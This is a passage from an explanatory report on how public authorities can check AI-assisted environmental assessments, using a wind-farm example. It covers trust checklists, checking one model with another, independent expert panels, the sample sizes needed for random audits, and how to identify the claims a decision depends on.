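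The checklist raised trust without clearly improving performance. It's also unclear whether the officers should have trusted the face-matching tool more, since its algorithm was right only about 56% of the time on difficult images, little better than chance. The high-scoring version showed the AI's confidence and a page of further details, which improved its documentation but not its accuracy. Both versions asked for the officer's own judgement first, so the experiment can't show whether that step helped.

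The same people rated each tool on the checklist and then on trust, so it is unsurprising that the two ratings were correlated. Salehi and colleagues leave open whether a high score shows that a system deserves trust. An authority could use such a checklist to find missing documentation, but it should not accept a high score as a substitute for testing the software on known cases.

### Asking a second model

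Checking one AI with another is inexpensive, so many authorities will be tempted to do it. However, the appearance of a check can increase people's trust in the AI being checked. In an experiment, Irons and colleagues told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer, although the same model produced both the answers and the explanations. Participants trusted the explanations no more than other groups trusted the passages or articles, but they did put more trust in the AI that had supplied the answers.

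Two different models can also make the same errors, as the comparison of more than 350 models showed. Suppose a report contains ten false claims and a second model catches 80% of the errors it can detect. If it can detect all ten, two remain. If five of them are errors that both models miss, it catches four of the other five, and six remain. Adding more models that miss the same five errors could never bring the number below five.

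A second check is more useful if it uses different evidence. If the noise chapter covers only six of a wind farm's twelve turbines, another chatbot asked whether the chapter looks right will see only those six. If it also has the site plan and is asked to list every difference, it can find the other six. For citations, searching a journal database is better than asking another language model, because the database returns only records it holds. The search will catch a study that doesn't exist, but not a real study that has been misreported.

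A second model's objections can be useful leads, but its approval is much weaker evidence, particularly if nobody has tested how many planted errors it finds.

### Independent reviewers

The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment, where Nooteboom works, reviews assessments for Dutch authorities. For each case it forms a panel of experts who are not involved in the project. They check whether the report contains the information needed for the decision, and the commission publishes their advice. The authority decides whether to approve the project, and the commission does not advise on that choice. Dutch law requires this review for strategic assessments, but it is generally voluntary for individual projects.

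A panel like this addresses two weaknesses of a signed declaration. The developer does not choose the reviewers, so they have less reason to want a low noise figure, and they know enough acoustics to recognise an implausible one. Because the advice is public, neighbours and other experts can criticise it. A commission that sees many reports could also notice when the same software repeats a mistake, which an authority that handles one wind farm a decade would not.

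An expert panel can be independent of the developer and still lack independent evidence. If the panel reads only the finished chapter, it may miss a fault in the data, just as the officer did. If its members use the same language model as the consultants, they may repeat its errors and omissions. The panel also cannot observe how many geese will avoid turbines that have not been built. It provides the strongest check when it can demand the inputs, recalculate the important figures and commission new measurements if necessary.

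Panels are also expensive, and most small authorities have nothing like the Dutch commission. They could share a panel, or ask an outside specialist to review only the noise and bird chapters. It matters most that the authority selects the reviewer and decides what to check.

### What a random audit can prove

An authority that can't check all 200 claims in a report can check a random sample. Suppose a share p of the claims is false. The chance that one randomly chosen claim is correct is 1 − p, so the chance that n of them are all correct is about (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

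(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If n randomly chosen claims are all correct, the authority can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of all the claims are false. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If 60 claims are checked and all are correct, the limit is 5%. To support "under 1%", the authority needs about 300 claims, all correct. The same limit applies to software tests.

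If the authority finds a single false claim among the 60, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 8%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 5% despite one error, it would have needed to plan a sample of 93 claims. It should fix the sample size beforehand, because an auditor who keeps adding claims until the result looks good will eventually get one that does.

The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every false claim. If the checker catches only a share s of them, the limit becomes 3/(sn).

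| How well the checker spots false claims | What 60 apparently correct claims support | Sample needed to support "under 5%" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | under 5% | 60 |
| 80% | about 6% or less | 75 |
| 40% | about 12% or less | 150 |

The last row uses the catch rate of people who relied on AI explanations in Irons and colleagues' experiment. An authority that relied on such explanations to audit a report would need to check two and a half times as many claims, which would cancel the time saved.

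The authority must choose the claims itself, with a random number generator, from a numbered list. The calculation doesn't apply if the consultant chooses them or the officer picks whichever are easiest to look up. It also covers only the report the sample came from. A clean audit of the wind farm report is weak evidence about the next project, where the consultants may use a new version of the software or assign a less careful junior.

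### The error that matters most

An audit can estimate a report's error rate correctly and still miss the error that matters most to the decision. Suppose 199 of the report's 200 claims are true, and the false one is that no geese roost in the northern field. The error rate is only 0.5%, but four turbines will go up beside a roost. A random sample of 60 claims has a 70% chance of missing the false one. Even if the audit correctly concludes that under 5% of the claims are false, that doesn't show whether the claim about the geese is true.

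Random sampling is as likely to pick a trivial claim as an important one, so the authority should first identify the claims the conclusion depends on and check all of them. The officer can find them by asking how the conclusion would change if a claim were wrong. A misspelled parish name would change nothing. If the software left out six turbines, including them would push the noise over the limit. If 97% of the geese avoid the turbines instead of 98%, the predicted deaths rise by half.

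Suppose the conclusion depends on 12 of the 200 claims. The officer could check those 12 fully, along with a sample of 60 from the other 188. At 15 minutes each, the 72 checks would take 18 hours, instead of 50 for the whole report. The 12 will probably take longer than average, because checking them means going back to the data, recalculating a figure or sending an ecologist to the field. No one can fully confirm some of them, such as the avoidance rate, before the turbines are built. For those, the officer should work out how large an error would change the decision, and judge whether an error that large is plausible.

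Even checking every claim in the report won't reveal what it leaves out, such as the second farmhouse if the noise chapter never mentions it. Financial auditors look for omissions by tracing receipts forward to the accounts, as well as tracing entries in the accounts back to receipts. The officer can likewise pick houses on the map, letters from residents and pages of the ecologist's notebook, and look for each of them in the report.
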